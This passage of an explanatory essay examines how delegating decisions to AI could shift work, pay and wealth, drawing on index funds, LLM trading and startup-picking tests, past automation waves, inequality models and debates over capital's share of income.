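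Amodei then criticised his rivals for repeating slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products" (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*). *Amodei says he does not want to 'surrender human free will'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI work, agreed with this criticism. Axios stood by its report, and *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) notes that Amodei's post did not address his earlier remarks on the subject. The AI companies all have a commercial interest in seeming trustworthy, and Anthropic had listed its shares only the week before.

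The two sides disagree less than the headlines suggested, since both want people to govern society and both sell systems that do more and more work unsupervised. Running a company doesn't fit neatly into either of Amodei's two categories, because it consists largely of tasks but also gives whoever does it power over employees and customers who have no vote on the board. Altman could consistently want an AI chief executive for OpenAI and human control of society, as long as few companies followed his example. If most large companies did, AI would decide where many people worked and what they paid for goods, even though no government had given it that power.

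## Investors who hand decisions to machines

Investors began to hand decisions to rules and machines about fifty years ago, well before executives did. Their experience therefore tests the third premise, that competition spreads delegation. Index funds, which Americans could first buy in the 1970s, use a rule to choose shares. Quantitative funds trade using mathematical models that people design. Most recently, language models have begun to research investments and, mainly in experiments, to choose them.

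### Index funds

An index fund doesn't try to beat the market. It buys all the shares in an index such as the S&P 500, or a representative sample, so nobody has to judge the companies. Since investors together own the whole market, the average dollar earns the market's return before costs. An active fund, whose managers choose the shares, can beat that return only if other investors fall short of it, and its customers pay for the managers' work.

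*Trends in the Expenses and Fees of Funds, 2025* (Li, 2026) gives figures from the Investment Company Institute (ICI), the American fund industry's association. In 2025, the average yearly fee was 0.64% of assets at active equity mutual funds and 0.05% at index equity mutual funds. On savings of $100,000, those fees come to $640 and $50. Index funds' share of the assets in long-term American funds rose from 19% in 2010 to 52% in 2025. ICI's *Active and Index Investing, June 2026* (2026) gives a figure of 53.7% for June 2026. Index funds held 63.8% of the assets in funds that buy American stocks, but only 38.2% of those in bond funds.

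Index funds grew from 19% to 52% of the market in 15 years, which implies a growth advantage of about 0.1 a year under the market-share formula used earlier for firms that delegate to AI. At that rate, going from 1% of a market to half takes 46 years, roughly as long as index funds took. Competition did spread delegation, but slowly, even though anyone could look up the fees and most savers could switch easily.

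Index funds beat the typical fund manager after fees because they cost less, not because they are better at judging companies. Executives face no similar rival, because no simple rule lets a firm earn its industry's average profit without making decisions.

### Who lost decisions, and who lost work

A saver who moves from an active fund to an index fund gives up hardly any decisions, because a manager was already choosing her shares. She keeps her wealth and pays lower fees, while the manager loses work.

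The saver had probably already given up her votes as well. American investment companies held 33% of the country's corporate shares at the end of 2025, and funds normally leave voting to their advisers, as ICI's *US-Registered Investment Companies* (2026) explains. In the year to June 2025 they supported management's proposals 92% of the time, though most of those proposals were uncontroversial. Advisers still decide how to vote even where a rule has replaced stock selection. Whether shareholders could control companies run by AI is a separate question.

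Stock pickers have lost market share, but not necessarily income. ICI's figures imply that assets in active funds rose from about $8 trillion in 2010 to $17.6 trillion in 2025, helped by rising markets. Over the same period, the average fee at active equity funds fell from 0.96% to 0.64%. If other active funds cut their fees as much, active funds' total fee income rose by nearly half, roughly in line with consumer prices. There were still 8,721 active funds in June 2026, compared with 2,590 index funds.

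These figures don't show how many stock pickers lost their jobs or how much those who remain earn. ICI counts 1.1 million fund-related jobs in the United States, but that includes record-keeping and administration. Smaller firms have lost market share. The five largest firms now manage 58% of mutual fund and exchange-traded fund assets, up from 35% in 2005.

Traders, who carry out the orders, have been easier to replace. Goldman Sachs had about 600 people trading shares at its New York headquarters in 2000. By 2017 only two were left, and about 200 engineers supported the software that did the rest of the trading.

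In contrast, some of the people who built trading machines became extremely rich. Jim Simons, a mathematician who founded the quantitative firm Renaissance Technologies, had a fortune of about $30 billion when he died in 2024. He and the traders all worked in finance when computers took over trading, but he owned part of a firm whose models made money, while most traders sold only their labour. Cheap AI may not make it much easier to do what he did. Hedgeweek's *No, AI isn't lowering the barrier to entry for quant hedge funds* argues that success still depends on data, infrastructure and capital.

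Simple quantitative strategies have become cheap, because customers won't pay much for a rule that anyone can apply. "Strategic-beta" funds follow a published rule, such as favouring shares with low prices relative to profits. According to Morningstar's *US Fund Fee Study 2026* (2026), they charged an average of 0.16% in 2025, compared with 0.57% for active funds.

### Why a shared advantage disappears

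In 1980 the economists Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz explained why competition reduces investors' advantages but can't remove them. Research costs money, and if share prices already reflected everything it could reveal, investors couldn't earn that money back and would stop doing research. Prices would then become less accurate, and research would pay again. The market settles where prices are just inaccurate enough for investors to recover the cost of research.

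A simple example, which is not their model, shows the effect of cheaper research. Suppose some shares trade below their true value, and each share bought raises the price by the same amount. If n funds know this and each buys the quantity that maximizes its profit, together they close all but 1/(n + 1) of the gap between price and true value. Each fund earns 4/(n + 1)² of what one fund would earn alone.

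If a lone fund would earn $100 million a year and the research costs $4 million, funds keep entering until there are nine. Each then earns $4 million, which just covers its costs, and a tenth of the gap between price and value remains. If AI cuts the cost of research to $40,000, funds enter until there are 99, and only 1% of the gap remains. Prices are more accurate, but the funds still only break even.

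If all investors used similar AI, its analysis would earn them little more than the market return. To do better, an investor would need something the others lacked, such as private data, cheaper trading or access to deals open to few people. Someone who kept trading on her own judgement would probably lose money to investors with better analysis. She could avoid this by buying an index fund, but an executive whose competitors use better systems has no similar option.

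The example assumes that the analysis is right. If investors all rely on the same mistaken analysis, they can buy the same shares and then all have to sell at once. Crowding into the same shares has already hurt hedge funds, which are lightly regulated funds for large investors. *Hedge Fund Stock Pickers Lost 2.9% in a Week* (2026) cites Goldman Sachs data on three types of hedge fund, including stock pickers and funds that trade on models. From the start of the pandemic to the end of 2025, the three types never all fell by more than 0.8% on the same day. In 2026 it happened three times. The funds had crowded into the shares of AI-related companies, but nobody has shown that shared AI tools were the cause.

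### Can language models pick shares?

AI models have done badly in public trading contests. In the first Alpha Arena, run by the startup Nof1 in late 2025, four of six models lost money trading cryptocurrencies, and ChatGPT lost 63% of its funds (Protos' *LLM crypto trading contest finds LLMs can’t trade crypto*). Nof1 then gave eight models $10,000 for each of four two-week contests trading American technology shares. The models lost about a third of the money overall, and only six of the 32 results were profitable, according to ThinkAdvisor (2026). With the same instructions, Grok placed 158 trades and Qwen placed 1,418.

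Longer contests have had more mixed results. HKU Business School's *Testing AI in the Real World* (2026) describes ten models that each traded currencies, metals and a share index for six weeks with $100,000. Their returns ranged from a 15.1% loss to a 9.9% gain. Six weeks is still too short to separate skill from luck, and researchers can't replay the same weeks with a newer model.

Researchers can instead test a model on past prices, but its training data may already include the outcomes. Wang (2026), in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, asked GPT-5.6 Luna how individual shares had moved over 20-day periods in 2022, without giving it any data. It got the direction right 75% of the time, compared with 53% for always guessing the more common direction. It was much less accurate for periods after its training data ended.

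A test can also overstate returns if it lets a strategy trade on news before it is published. Wang tested a simple rule that bought shares after good company news and bet against them after bad news. When the test matched headlines to prices by date, the rule earned 0.32% a trade, because it could buy at the closing price on news that came out that evening. When it had to wait for publication and trade the next morning, it lost 0.07% a trade. Such flaws are common in published research. *Evaluating LLM Trading Agents* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 18 studies and found that none fully dealt with the timing of information, the model's memory or trading costs.

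For the main test, Wang hid company names and dates in some runs and showed the models each headline only after its publication. Six models traded shares in 56 large American companies through the crash and rebound of 2020, the falling market of 2022 and the rising market of 2026. Wang then separated the return that came from holding the market or popular types of share, such as those of fast-growing companies, from alpha, the remaining return that could reflect skill. Across 91 runs, no model had a statistically significant alpha, and the average was −2.3% a year. The models' trades also did no better than buying or selling a random share from the same industry on the same day.

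The models bought shares of companies with good news, but did just as well without any headlines. In the 2020 crash they sold near the bottom, cutting the average portion of their money in stocks from 69% to 14%, and bought back late. They were much better at following instructions. When Wang told GPT-5.6 Luna to keep 30% of its money in cash in uncertain markets, it held far less in stocks in all six comparisons.

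High returns can hide a lack of skill. *AI cannot pick stocks* (Klement, 2026) describes a test by Tsinghua University researchers in which Qwen 3.6 Plus gained 85.3% on Chinese shares, while the index gained 36.9%. But Wang reports that most of the models' returns in that study came from exposure to the market and to particular styles of stock.

These results don't rule out skill in stronger systems. Wang's models were small or mid-sized, and a single one-year run could have revealed only a very large alpha, of about 14% a year. The models also lacked the private data and fast trading of a large fund. A fund with a profitable AI system would have good reason to keep it secret, because competitors would copy it, so public tests are likely to miss the best systems.

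Most professional investors still use language models for research and leave trades to people. Mannix (2026) reports in *New LLMs are proving to be surprisingly good quants* that by early 2026 newer models could plausibly help with quantitative research. Situational Awareness, a hedge fund founded by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, pays about $18 million a year for Claude to help pick shares. The fund lost 65% of its value in one quarter of 2026. In *AI-Driven Hedge Fund Spends $49,315 a Day On Claude*, Duprey (2026) attributes the loss mainly to borrowing, which reached four times the fund's own capital, so the loss is weak evidence about the quality of Claude's advice.

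### Choosing startups

Venture capital funds buy stakes in young companies, most of which fail, hoping that a few will succeed spectacularly. *VCBench* (Chen, Ternasky and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models could pick successful founders. The researchers collected profiles of 9,000 founders, mostly American, using only information from before each company started. They counted a founder as successful if the company raised more than $500 million, or was sold or listed on the stock market at a value above that. They included extra successes to make the test more reliable, so about 9% of the founders were successful, compared with 1.9% in reality.

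| Who chose | Share of picks that succeeded | Share of all successes found |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 59.1% | 3.0% |
| GPT-5 | 53.7% | 4.3% |
| GPT-4o | 29.1% | 16.2% |
| Leading venture firms, scaled to the test | About 26% | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 12.6% | 69.1% |
| Random choice | 9% | – |

DeepSeek-V3 was accurate because it chose only about 40 founders. GPT-4o chose about 450 and had the best overall score, which gave more weight to accuracy than to the number of successes found. If GPT-4o recognised successes and failures as reliably among ordinary founders as in the test, about 7.4% of its picks would succeed, compared with 5.6% of leading firms' early investments.

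Models could again have had access to the outcomes. With web search, Gemini 2.5 Pro identified 77% of a sample of successful founders from profiles that left out their names but kept details such as employers. After the researchers removed or blurred those details, it identified 15%. GPT-4o's accuracy was 45.8% on the more detailed profiles and 29.1% on the final ones. Some of that drop may reflect the loss of useful information, but Chen and colleagues suspect that more of it came from the model recognising fewer founders.

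*The Gaining Paths to Investment Success* (2025) avoids the problem by testing a model on 2,510 startups that got their first funding after the model's training data ended. But big successes typically take 8 to 12 years, so by the time researchers know which of today's startups succeeded, the models they tested will be long out of date.

Predicting which founders will succeed may not require a language model. *Predicting Founder Success Without an LLM* (2026) describes a much simpler statistical program that scored almost as well as GPT-4o on the public half of the data. The program runs on a laptop in under two minutes and relies on signs such as the ranking of a founder's university and whether the founder has sold a company before. Any investor can see these signs, so founders who do well on them can probably ask for more money.

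VCBench leaves out the price of the investment, which matters as much as the choice of founder. A fund that invests $1 million in a startup worth $10 million gets 10% of it, but only 2.5% if the startup is worth $40 million. Suppose 7.4% of such companies later sell for $500 million, the rest fail and nobody else invests. With the same skill at choosing founders, the fund would get back an average of $3.7 million per investment at the lower price but lose money at the higher one, where it would get back only $925,000.

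### Access, reputation and a seat on the board

Anyone with the money can buy a share in a listed company, but a startup's founder can choose between investors. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that competition and reputation limit which deals a venture firm can get, but their test does not account for these limits.

Suppose an AI system picks 100 founders, seven of whom will succeed. Famous firms want many of the same founders and win 25 of the deals, including five of the seven future successes. A new fund that follows the system's advice gets the other 75, of whom two succeed. Its success rate is 2.7%, not far above the 1.9% for startups in general, even though 7% of the system's picks succeed. The fund could compete by deciding faster or paying more, but paying more would reduce its return.

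Famous investors can help a startup recruit staff and raise more money, and they often sit on its board. Delaware requires directors to be human, so a fund run by AI would still need people to fill those seats. AI could analyse or even negotiate the terms of a deal, but a founder might prefer an investor she trusts to support her when the company is in trouble.

Partners in venture firms might still hand over the investment decisions. A partner could let AI choose the startups and spend her time persuading founders to accept the money. She would keep her job, and probably her share of the profits, because her reputation would still be scarce even if good analysis were plentiful. The firm's junior analysts would be more likely to lose their jobs.

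Reputation probably protects private equity investors less. They often buy whole companies from owners who mainly want the highest price, so a newcomer with enough money could compete for many deals. Investors still have to persuade banks to lend and managers to cooperate. But once they own a company, they can let AI make its decisions, as Skyfall did with its three businesses. Private equity partners could therefore hand over decisions at the companies they buy before they give up any of their own.

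## Who lost from earlier automation, and who would lose now

When computers took over share trading, most of the traders at Goldman Sachs lost their jobs, while the owners of the best trading models became very rich. The traders were neither poor nor unskilled. Some earlier machines also took work from people who earned more than their neighbours, although people often assume that machines replaced only the unskilled before AI.

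### Four waves of automation

| Wave | Who lost | Who gained | How long adjustment took |
|---|---|---|---|
| Textile machines, about 1800–1850 | Handloom weavers and cloth finishers | Factory owners and buyers of cloth | Average wages rose from about the 1830s, and most workers shared the gains only after about 1850 |
| Electrical and office machines, such as automatic telephone exchanges, 1920–1940 | Women already working as operators | Telephone companies, and employers of typists and waitresses | A decade or less for new workers, longer for operators |
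| Computers, from about 1970 | Clerks and others who did routine work | University graduates | Demand was still shifting after 28 years |
| Industrial robots, from about 1990 | Workers in areas where factories used robots | Factory owners, and buyers in other areas | Losses were still visible after 17 years |

In 1806 a British weaver who worked a handloom at home earned about 240 old pence a week, twice as much as a cotton factory worker. By 1820 he earned 99 pence, while factory pay had hardly changed. *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* (Acemoglu and Johnson, 2024) uses the weavers to show that higher productivity doesn't always raise wages. The economist David Ricardo told Parliament in 1819 that machinery did not reduce the demand for labour, but he changed his mind within two years.

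Weavers had gained from the spinning machines that came before the power loom. In the early 1700s, spinning 100 pounds of cotton took more than 50,000 hours of work, and by about 1795 it took 300. Cheap yarn created so much demand for weaving that many former spinners became weavers. When the power loom arrived, no other industry was growing fast enough to give the weavers new work.

The power loom doesn't fully explain the fall in handloom weavers' pay. In 1820 Britain had only about 14,000 power looms and still had 240,000 handloom weavers, 56,000 more than in 1806. Handloom weavers outnumbered cotton factory workers until 1833, according to MIT Stone Center's *What can the early Industrial Revolution teach us about technology and work* (2026). Weaving was easy to learn, so competition among weavers probably caused much of the fall in pay. A well-paid occupation can therefore become poorly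 paid long before machines do most of its work.

The croppers of Yorkshire had a skill that took much longer to learn. They trimmed the surface of woollen cloth with shears weighing 40 or 50 pounds. *Who were the Luddites?*, an article on a left-wing website, describes them as highly organised and much better paid than other workers. The shearing frame replaced nearly all of them in about ten years. History Today's *Yorkshire’s Luddites* recounts that croppers were at the centre of the Luddite attacks on machines in Yorkshire in 1812.

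Automatic telephone switches hurt women who were already operators more than young women who entered the job market later. In the early 1900s, an operator connected each call by plugging a wire into a switchboard. Between 1920 and 1940, the telephone company AT&T installed automatic switches city by city. *Answering the Call of Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2020) compares cities that had changed over with similar ones that had not. After the change, the number of women aged 16 to 25 who worked as operators fell by 50% to 80%. Young women's overall employment did not fall, because more of them became typists, secretaries or restaurant workers. Women who were already operators were less likely to be working a decade later than similar women, and those with jobs were more likely to have moved to lower-paying occupations.

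Computers took over a different kind of task. Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003), in *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change*, argue that computers replace people in tasks that follow explicit rules, such as routine bookkeeping, and make people more productive at solving unfamiliar problems and communicating. Much of the routine work was in offices and factories and paid middling wages. Many low-paid jobs, such as cleaning hotel rooms, were safer because computers couldn't do them. Autor and colleagues estimate that these changes in tasks explain 60% of the shift in demand towards university-educated workers between 1970 and 1998. Nearly half of the effect came from changes within jobs that kept the same name.

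Industrial robots mainly affected manual workers in factories. In *Robots and Jobs* (2020), Acemoglu and Restrepo compared 722 local labour markets in the United States. American firms added about one robot per thousand workers between 1990 and 2007. MIT's Sloan School of Management reports that this reduced wages in the average area by 0.77% compared with areas that had no exposure to robots. The national effect was smaller, because cheaper goods also helped people elsewhere. *Robots and Jobs* estimates that wages fell by 0.42% nationally and the employment rate by 0.2 percentage points.

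Workers' losses from earlier automation depended on whether a machine could do their task at a lower cost and whether they had something else to sell. Wage level did not decide who lost, since well-paid croppers lost out while low-paid hotel cleaners did not.

### How a task model separates gains from losses

Economists now analyse automation with task models, which treat an industry's output as the result of many tasks that firms assign to machines or to workers with different skills. *Tasks At Work* (Acemoglu, Kong and Restrepo, 2024) reviews this approach. Automation moves some tasks from people to machines, which economists call displacement. It also raises productivity, so customers pay less or buy more. New tasks can then give people more to do.

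Rockall, Tavares and Pizzinelli (2025), in *AI Adoption and Inequality*, a working paper for the International Monetary Fund, use a simple version in which average pay in an occupation is

pay = (1 − α) × η × Y / l

Here α is the share of the occupation's tasks that machines do, η is the fraction of total spending that goes to its services, Y is the economy's total output and l is the number of workers.

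In an imaginary economy with an output of $1 trillion, customers spend 1%, or $10 billion, on accounting. Software does a fifth of the tasks, so $8 billion is left for 100,000 accountants, or $80,000 each. If AI raises the machines' share to half, displacement cuts their pay to $50,000. If AI also makes the economy 10% more productive, pay recovers to $55,000. New work, such as checking the accounts that other companies' AI systems produce, might raise people's share of the tasks to 60% and their pay to $66,000. Without the new work, the economy would have to grow by 60% to restore pay to $80,000.

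In the model, all accountants keep their jobs and accept lower pay. Firms might instead keep salaries at $80,000 and dismiss people. After displacement alone, the remaining $5 billion would pay for 62,500 accountants, so 37,500 would lose their jobs. The formula also has η fixed unless AI makes accountants' remaining work more valuable. If lower fees led customers to spend a larger fraction of their money on accounting, the loss would be smaller.

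An average can hide large differences between people with the same job. *Job Transformation, Specialization, and the Labor Market Effects of AI* (Freund and Mann, 2025) shows that automation changes which skills an occupation rewards. If AI prepares the accounts, an accountant who is good at calming worried clients may earn more than before, while a colleague whose main strength was preparing them may earn less.

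### AI exposes people with higher incomes

In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on the Labor Market*, Michael Webb (2020) compared the wording of patents with job descriptions. If patents often mention diagnosing disease, for example, jobs that involve diagnosis get a higher exposure score. Webb found that low-skilled jobs were most exposed to robots, middle-skilled jobs to software and highly skilled jobs to AI. Employment and pay later fell in jobs with high scores for robots or software. If AI had similar effects, it would narrow the gap between high and low wages but leave the top 1% unaffected, because exposure to AI peaked at around the 90th percentile of pay.

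That prediction is not much comfort to the people who direct firms. The patents Webb used predate ChatGPT, and the prediction covers wages but not business profit, which for many of the richest Americans depends on their own work.

Rockall and colleagues found a similar pattern among 28,588 British employees surveyed between 2016 and 2020. They ranked occupations by exposure to AI and counted the highest-ranked ones, which made up 30% of all hours worked, as exposed. About 60% of workers at the 90th percentile of income had exposed jobs, compared with 15% at the 10th percentile. For earlier automation, with the same cut-off, the shares were nearly 50% at the bottom and less than 20% at the top. But the sample leaves out entrepreneurs and the self-employed, so the study covers professionals and salaried executives better than founders.

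### Why pay gaps can narrow while inequality grows

Rockall and colleagues then used their model to predict inequality, which they measured with the Gini coefficient. It is 0 if everyone has the same amount and 100 if one person has everything.

| | Change in wage inequality | Change in wealth inequality |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier automation, 1980–2014 | +2.05 points | +6.89 points |
| AI, if it only replaces people | −1.73 points | +7.18 points |
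| AI, if it also makes some people's work more valuable | −0.22 points | Similar rise |

AI reduces wage inequality in the model because it takes tasks away from well-paid people, while low earners gain from a more productive economy. But firms also need more capital, and savings don't grow fast enough to meet the demand, so the return on capital rises. People with high incomes own most of the shares, so the best-paid employees gain more from their investments than they lose in wages.

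High earners are the most exposed to AI, but AI is also more likely to help them than to replace them, and allowing for this nearly eliminates the fall in wage inequality. The rise in wealth inequality depends less on this, but its size depends on other assumptions that Rockall and colleagues make: that only a tenth of households can invest in firms' capital, that nobody can change occupation, and that by 2048 AI will have shifted as much income from labour to capital as automation did between 1980 and 2014. Whether AI would raise capital's share of income by much more than that in the long run is a separate question.

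In an extended version of the model, firms choose how much AI to use, and they use more because high-paid work is expensive. If an AI system costs $15 an hour, replacing an hour of work saves $85 for a $100-an-hour lawyer but only $5 for a $20-an-hour clerk. This also means that taxing capital greatly reduces output and wages in the model. A 15% tax lowers the wealth Gini by 3.7 points, but firms adopt so much less AI that output is 26.9% lower and average wages are 11.8% lower. Those losses are nearly twice as large as they would have been for earlier automation.

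A small invented example shows how pay gaps and total inequality can move in opposite directions:

| | Income before AI | Income after AI |
|---|---|---|
| Manual worker | $30,000 | $33,000 |
| Professional | $120,000 | $90,000 |
| Owner | $400,000 | $600,000 |

With AI, the wage gap has narrowed but total income has become more unequal. The professional used to earn four times as much as the manual worker and now earns 2.7 times as much. The manual worker has a little more money but a smaller share of the total. The owner's share of all three incomes has risen from 73% to 83%, and the Gini coefficient from 45 to 52.

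Whether the professional is worse off overall depends on what she owns. The business makes $200,000 more than before, so she would need to own 15% of it to make up for her $30,000 pay cut. A senior partner with large investments might own the equivalent, but a lawyer who qualified last year almost certainly does not.

### Newer forecasts and the 2026 data

The most detailed recent forecast also predicts narrower pay gaps. In *Task-Specific Technical Change and Comparative Advantage*, Althoff and Reichardt (2026) built a model from the careers of Americans surveyed since 1979. AI can take over tasks and speed them up, but it can also simplify them, so that less skilled people can do jobs that used to exclude them. In the middle scenario, average wages rise by 28%, and the ratio between a high wage (the 90th percentile) and a low one (the 10th) falls by 24%. A high earner who used to make five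 times as much as a low earner would then make 3.8 times as much.

Simplification accounts for most of the narrowing. It reduces the value of verbal skills the most, so degrees in law, political science and philosophy lose value, while those in engineering and architecture gain. But less skilled workers have been slower to adopt AI. When Althoff and Reichardt include the cost of adopting it, the wage ratio falls by 15% and the rise in average wages shrinks to 0.3%.

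Other models predict the opposite. *Is AI Widening the Wage Gap?* (2026) uses language models to simulate the decisions of Chinese workers, and finds that repeated advances in AI steadily widen the gap between the best-paid and worst-paid tenths. Education subsidies for low-paid workers only partly offset this. In the model in *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026), workers whom AI can replace perfectly lose pay both in absolute terms and relative to everyone else, because their wage can't exceed the price of AI. Pay gaps would narrow if those workers were lawyers and widen if they were call-centre staff.

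Forecasts also differ because some cover wages and others all income. ESRI's *Challenges and opportunities posed by artificial intelligence for income inequality*, a study of Ireland, forecasts that job losses and higher income from capital will raise income inequality however quickly firms adopt AI. People who lose their jobs drop out of wage statistics but remain in income statistics, where they may be among the poorest.

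The 2026 data support parts of these forecasts. AI does seem to affect professional work first, as Webb predicted, but the recent fall in hiring has hurt the youngest and least-paid people in exposed occupations. This fits poorly with Althoff and Reichardt's forecast, since simplification should help less experienced people compete. When telephone exchanges were automated, by contrast, the existing operators suffered most. The fall in freelance writing and translation fits the prediction that verbal skills will lose value. Base pay has hardly changed in the American payroll data, so those data don't yet show whether AI will narrow or widen pay gaps.

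The forecast with adoption costs looks more realistic than the one without them. *Aggregate Gains from AI and Their Distribution* (Fan and Nguyen, 2026) studied how people used AI between January 2025 and February 2026 and valued the time saved at $2.7 trillion a year, or 3.4% of GDP. But in developing economies, AI use was largely confined to a small group of professionals.

### What protects each group

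Savings give professionals time that most manual workers don't have. For example, a professional who spends $80,000 a year and has saved $400,000 could live on her savings for five years while she retrained. A manual worker who spends $25,000 a year and has saved $3,000 would run out in about six weeks. In the British data, the best-paid employees had the most wealth and got a larger share of their income from sources other than wages than lower-paid employees did. Most chief executives of large companies could afford to retire. Many junior professionals, however, have student loans, and few have investments.

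Licensing laws also protect many professionals, but few manual workers or executives. Only licensed people can legally practise as doctors or represent clients in most courts, so a software company can't simply sell a robot surgeon or an AI barrister to the public. Nobody needs a licence to run a company, and most consultants and financial analysts don't need one either.

A licence protects professionals from unlicensed competitors better than it protects them from each other. Suppose a town has 30 licensed doctors, and AI lets each one treat three times as many patients. If the number of patients doesn't change, ten doctors could treat everyone, and licensing wouldn't protect the other 20. Keeping their jobs would take another rule, such as a limit on how many patients a doctor may see, and patients would pay more or wait longer as a result.

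Lawmakers can also take the protection away. English law had regulated skilled trades since the Statute of Artificers of 1563, and the croppers spent about a decade petitioning Parliament to enforce its rules on apprenticeship. Parliament repealed those rules in 1809 under pressure from manufacturers. Doctors and lawyers have much more political influence than the croppers had, but hospitals, insurers and large companies would save money if the rules protecting these professions were looser.

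The weavers' lack of political influence probably also made their losses worse. Fewer than 10% of British men could vote before 1832, and workers had no legal right to bargain together over pay. In August 1819 about 60,000 people, many of them angry about weavers' wages, gathered in Manchester to demand political reform. The authorities broke up the meeting by force. Factory owners, meanwhile, gained political influence as their industry grew. Modern manual workers can vote and join unions, which gives them more protection than the weavers had. Professionals can also write to a newspaper or draft a bill, many legislators are lawyers, and owners can pay lobbyists.

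Professionals may find it harder to move into other work than their education suggests. A lawyer who has spent 20 years learning tax law can't use most of that skill in another occupation, so she may have to start again on a junior salary. A warehouse worker who moves to a building site usually gives up less, and Althoff and Reichardt expect construction to become more important. They also find that older workers' prospects vary the most, because some happen to have skills that suit an economy with AI and others don't. A shareholder can move her money from one company to another in a day, but a founder who sells her shares can't also sell the reputation and experience that made her worth hiring.

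### Would displaced graduates destabilise politics?

Turchin, who uses statistics to study why societies fall into crisis, argues that the educated are the most dangerous people to displace. His first example is horses, which could not resist being replaced. Their number in the United States fell from 21 million to 3 million between 1900 and 1960, as cars and tractors spread. Workers without degrees have more power than horses, but Turchin thinks they rarely overthrow a government unless dissatisfied members of the elite organise them. Graduates who can't get the positions they expected, whom he calls "counter-elites", have the skills and contacts to organise such workers.

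Turchin argues that surplus graduates were the main force behind revolutions from 1848, when revolts spread across Europe, to the Arab Spring of 2011. He worries most about lawyers, since Robespierre, Lenin and Castro all had legal training. The United States had 1.5 lawyers per thousand people in 1970 and 4 in 2010. About a quarter of new law graduates started at around $190,000, about half started at around $60,000, and almost nobody started in between. Many in the lower-paid group owed $160,000 or more. Turchin cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that AI could automate 44% of legal work, and he expects a large shock to social stability within about a decade.

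The main problem with Turchin's method is how he selects cases. If researchers start with revolutions, they will often find frustrated graduates among the leaders, but this doesn't show how often frustrated graduates cause revolutions. Suppose 20 revolutions all followed a surplus of graduates, and 200 other surpluses passed peacefully. Every revolution would fit the theory, yet a surplus would lead to revolution only 9% of the time. Turchin writes that the usual outcome is a revolution or civil war and refers to a historical database, but he doesn't say how many surpluses ended each way. His only source for his claim about 1848 and the Arab Spring is a book by Jack Goldstone published in 1991, 20 years before the Arab Spring. Lawyers also lead many kinds of political movement, and Turchin's own list includes Lincoln and Gandhi.

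One reader, Peter Mott, objected that the United States has neither a large enough generation of angry young people nor a revolutionary story to unite them. Turchin agreed about the age structure but said it was not the most important cause. Mott also pointed out that Goldstone had later admitted understating the role of ideology. People need to believe that their rulers are unjust and that change would work, and unemployment alone doesn't convince them of that.

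The 44% figure measures exposure, not job losses. But the fall in junior hiring has hit people in their early twenties, many of them recent graduates, the group Turchin worries about. Displaced graduates could also use ordinary politics to press for licensing rules, taxes or public jobs. When a reader asked whether a reformer could still take power lawfully in the United States, Turchin pointed to the Progressive Era and the New Deal and asked why it could not happen again.

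## Would income shift from skilled labour to owners?

National income goes to people who work (the labour share) and people who own assets (the capital share). In Rockall and colleagues' model, AI moves as much income to capital as earlier automation did, and the best-paid employees still gain overall because they own shares. In the long run, the shift could be much larger, depending mainly on whether production with machines still requires people.

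### Why more capital has usually raised wages

Capital here means everything productive besides labour, such as vehicles, buildings and computers. A delivery firm with ten drivers gains little from an eleventh van. If every firm keeps buying vans, the return on a van falls and competition for drivers raises their pay.

A standard production function makes this precise:

Y = [aK^ρ + (1 − a)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

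Y is output, K is capital, L is labour, and a is the weight on capital. The elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ), measures how easily capital can replace labour. If each unit of capital and labour earns what the last unit of its kind adds to output, capital's share of income is aK^ρ / (aK^ρ + (1 − a)L^ρ).

Suppose a is 0.4 and each worker starts with one unit of capital, so the capital share is 40%. Capital per worker then rises tenfold:

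| | σ = 0.5 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Capital share | Falls to 6% | Rises to 68% |
| Wage | Rises 2.4-fold | Rises 1.9-fold |
| Total income from capital | Falls by 76% | Rises 5.9-fold |
| Income from each unit of capital | Falls by 98% | Falls by 41% |

Wages rise in both cases, so a growing capital share does not by itself make workers poorer. Not every owner gets richer either. Even if σ is 2, an owner who keeps the same capital while everyone else accumulates more loses 41% of her income.

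More capital raises wages unless it can replace labour perfectly. If it can, output is aK + (1 − a)L, and an extra machine adds to output but leaves the wage unchanged. Wages fall only if technology changes so that machines take over tasks that only people could do before.

### Could machines make everything?

The economist Thomas Piketty argued in 2013 that wealth tends to become ever more concentrated unless wars or other shocks interrupt the process. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, published in December 2025, the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued that Piketty was wrong about the past but would probably be right about a world with advanced AI. They cite a review of 2,419 estimates, which found that capital does not easily replace labour in the American economy. So when the rich accumulated capital, they lowered their own returns and raised other people's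 wages.

Full automation would remove this correction. Trammell and Patel define full automation as a state in which capital is abundant and machines can make every good or a close substitute for it. People might still work, perhaps for high wages, but production would no longer depend on them. Robots could build more robots without running out of people to operate them, and capital's share of income would approach 100%.

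Alex Imas, who directs research on the economics of advanced AI at Google DeepMind, doubts that the share must rise so far. In a 2026 conversation that Patel published as *Economics of AGI episode w Alex Imas and Phil Trammell*, he argued that people value some services partly because a person provides them. Even if AI did a doctor's paperwork and diagnosis, patients might still pay for a human doctor to explain the result. In one of his experiments, people offered much more for a unique art print when they believed a person had made it. If machine-made goods became so plentiful that people hardly wanted more of them, most spending could go to services provided by people.

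Trammell accepts that this is possible but expects the opposite. He imagines a Mongolian centuries ago predicting that, once people had enough yurts and yogurt, they would spend all their money on singers. Instead, people invented new things to buy, and singers' share of spending stayed tiny. Computing provides evidence for both sides. The number of transistors has grown at least a trillionfold while the share of the economy spent on computing has fallen. But Patel pointed out that the H100 AI chip now costs more to rent than it did three years ago, because better models have made its output more valuable.

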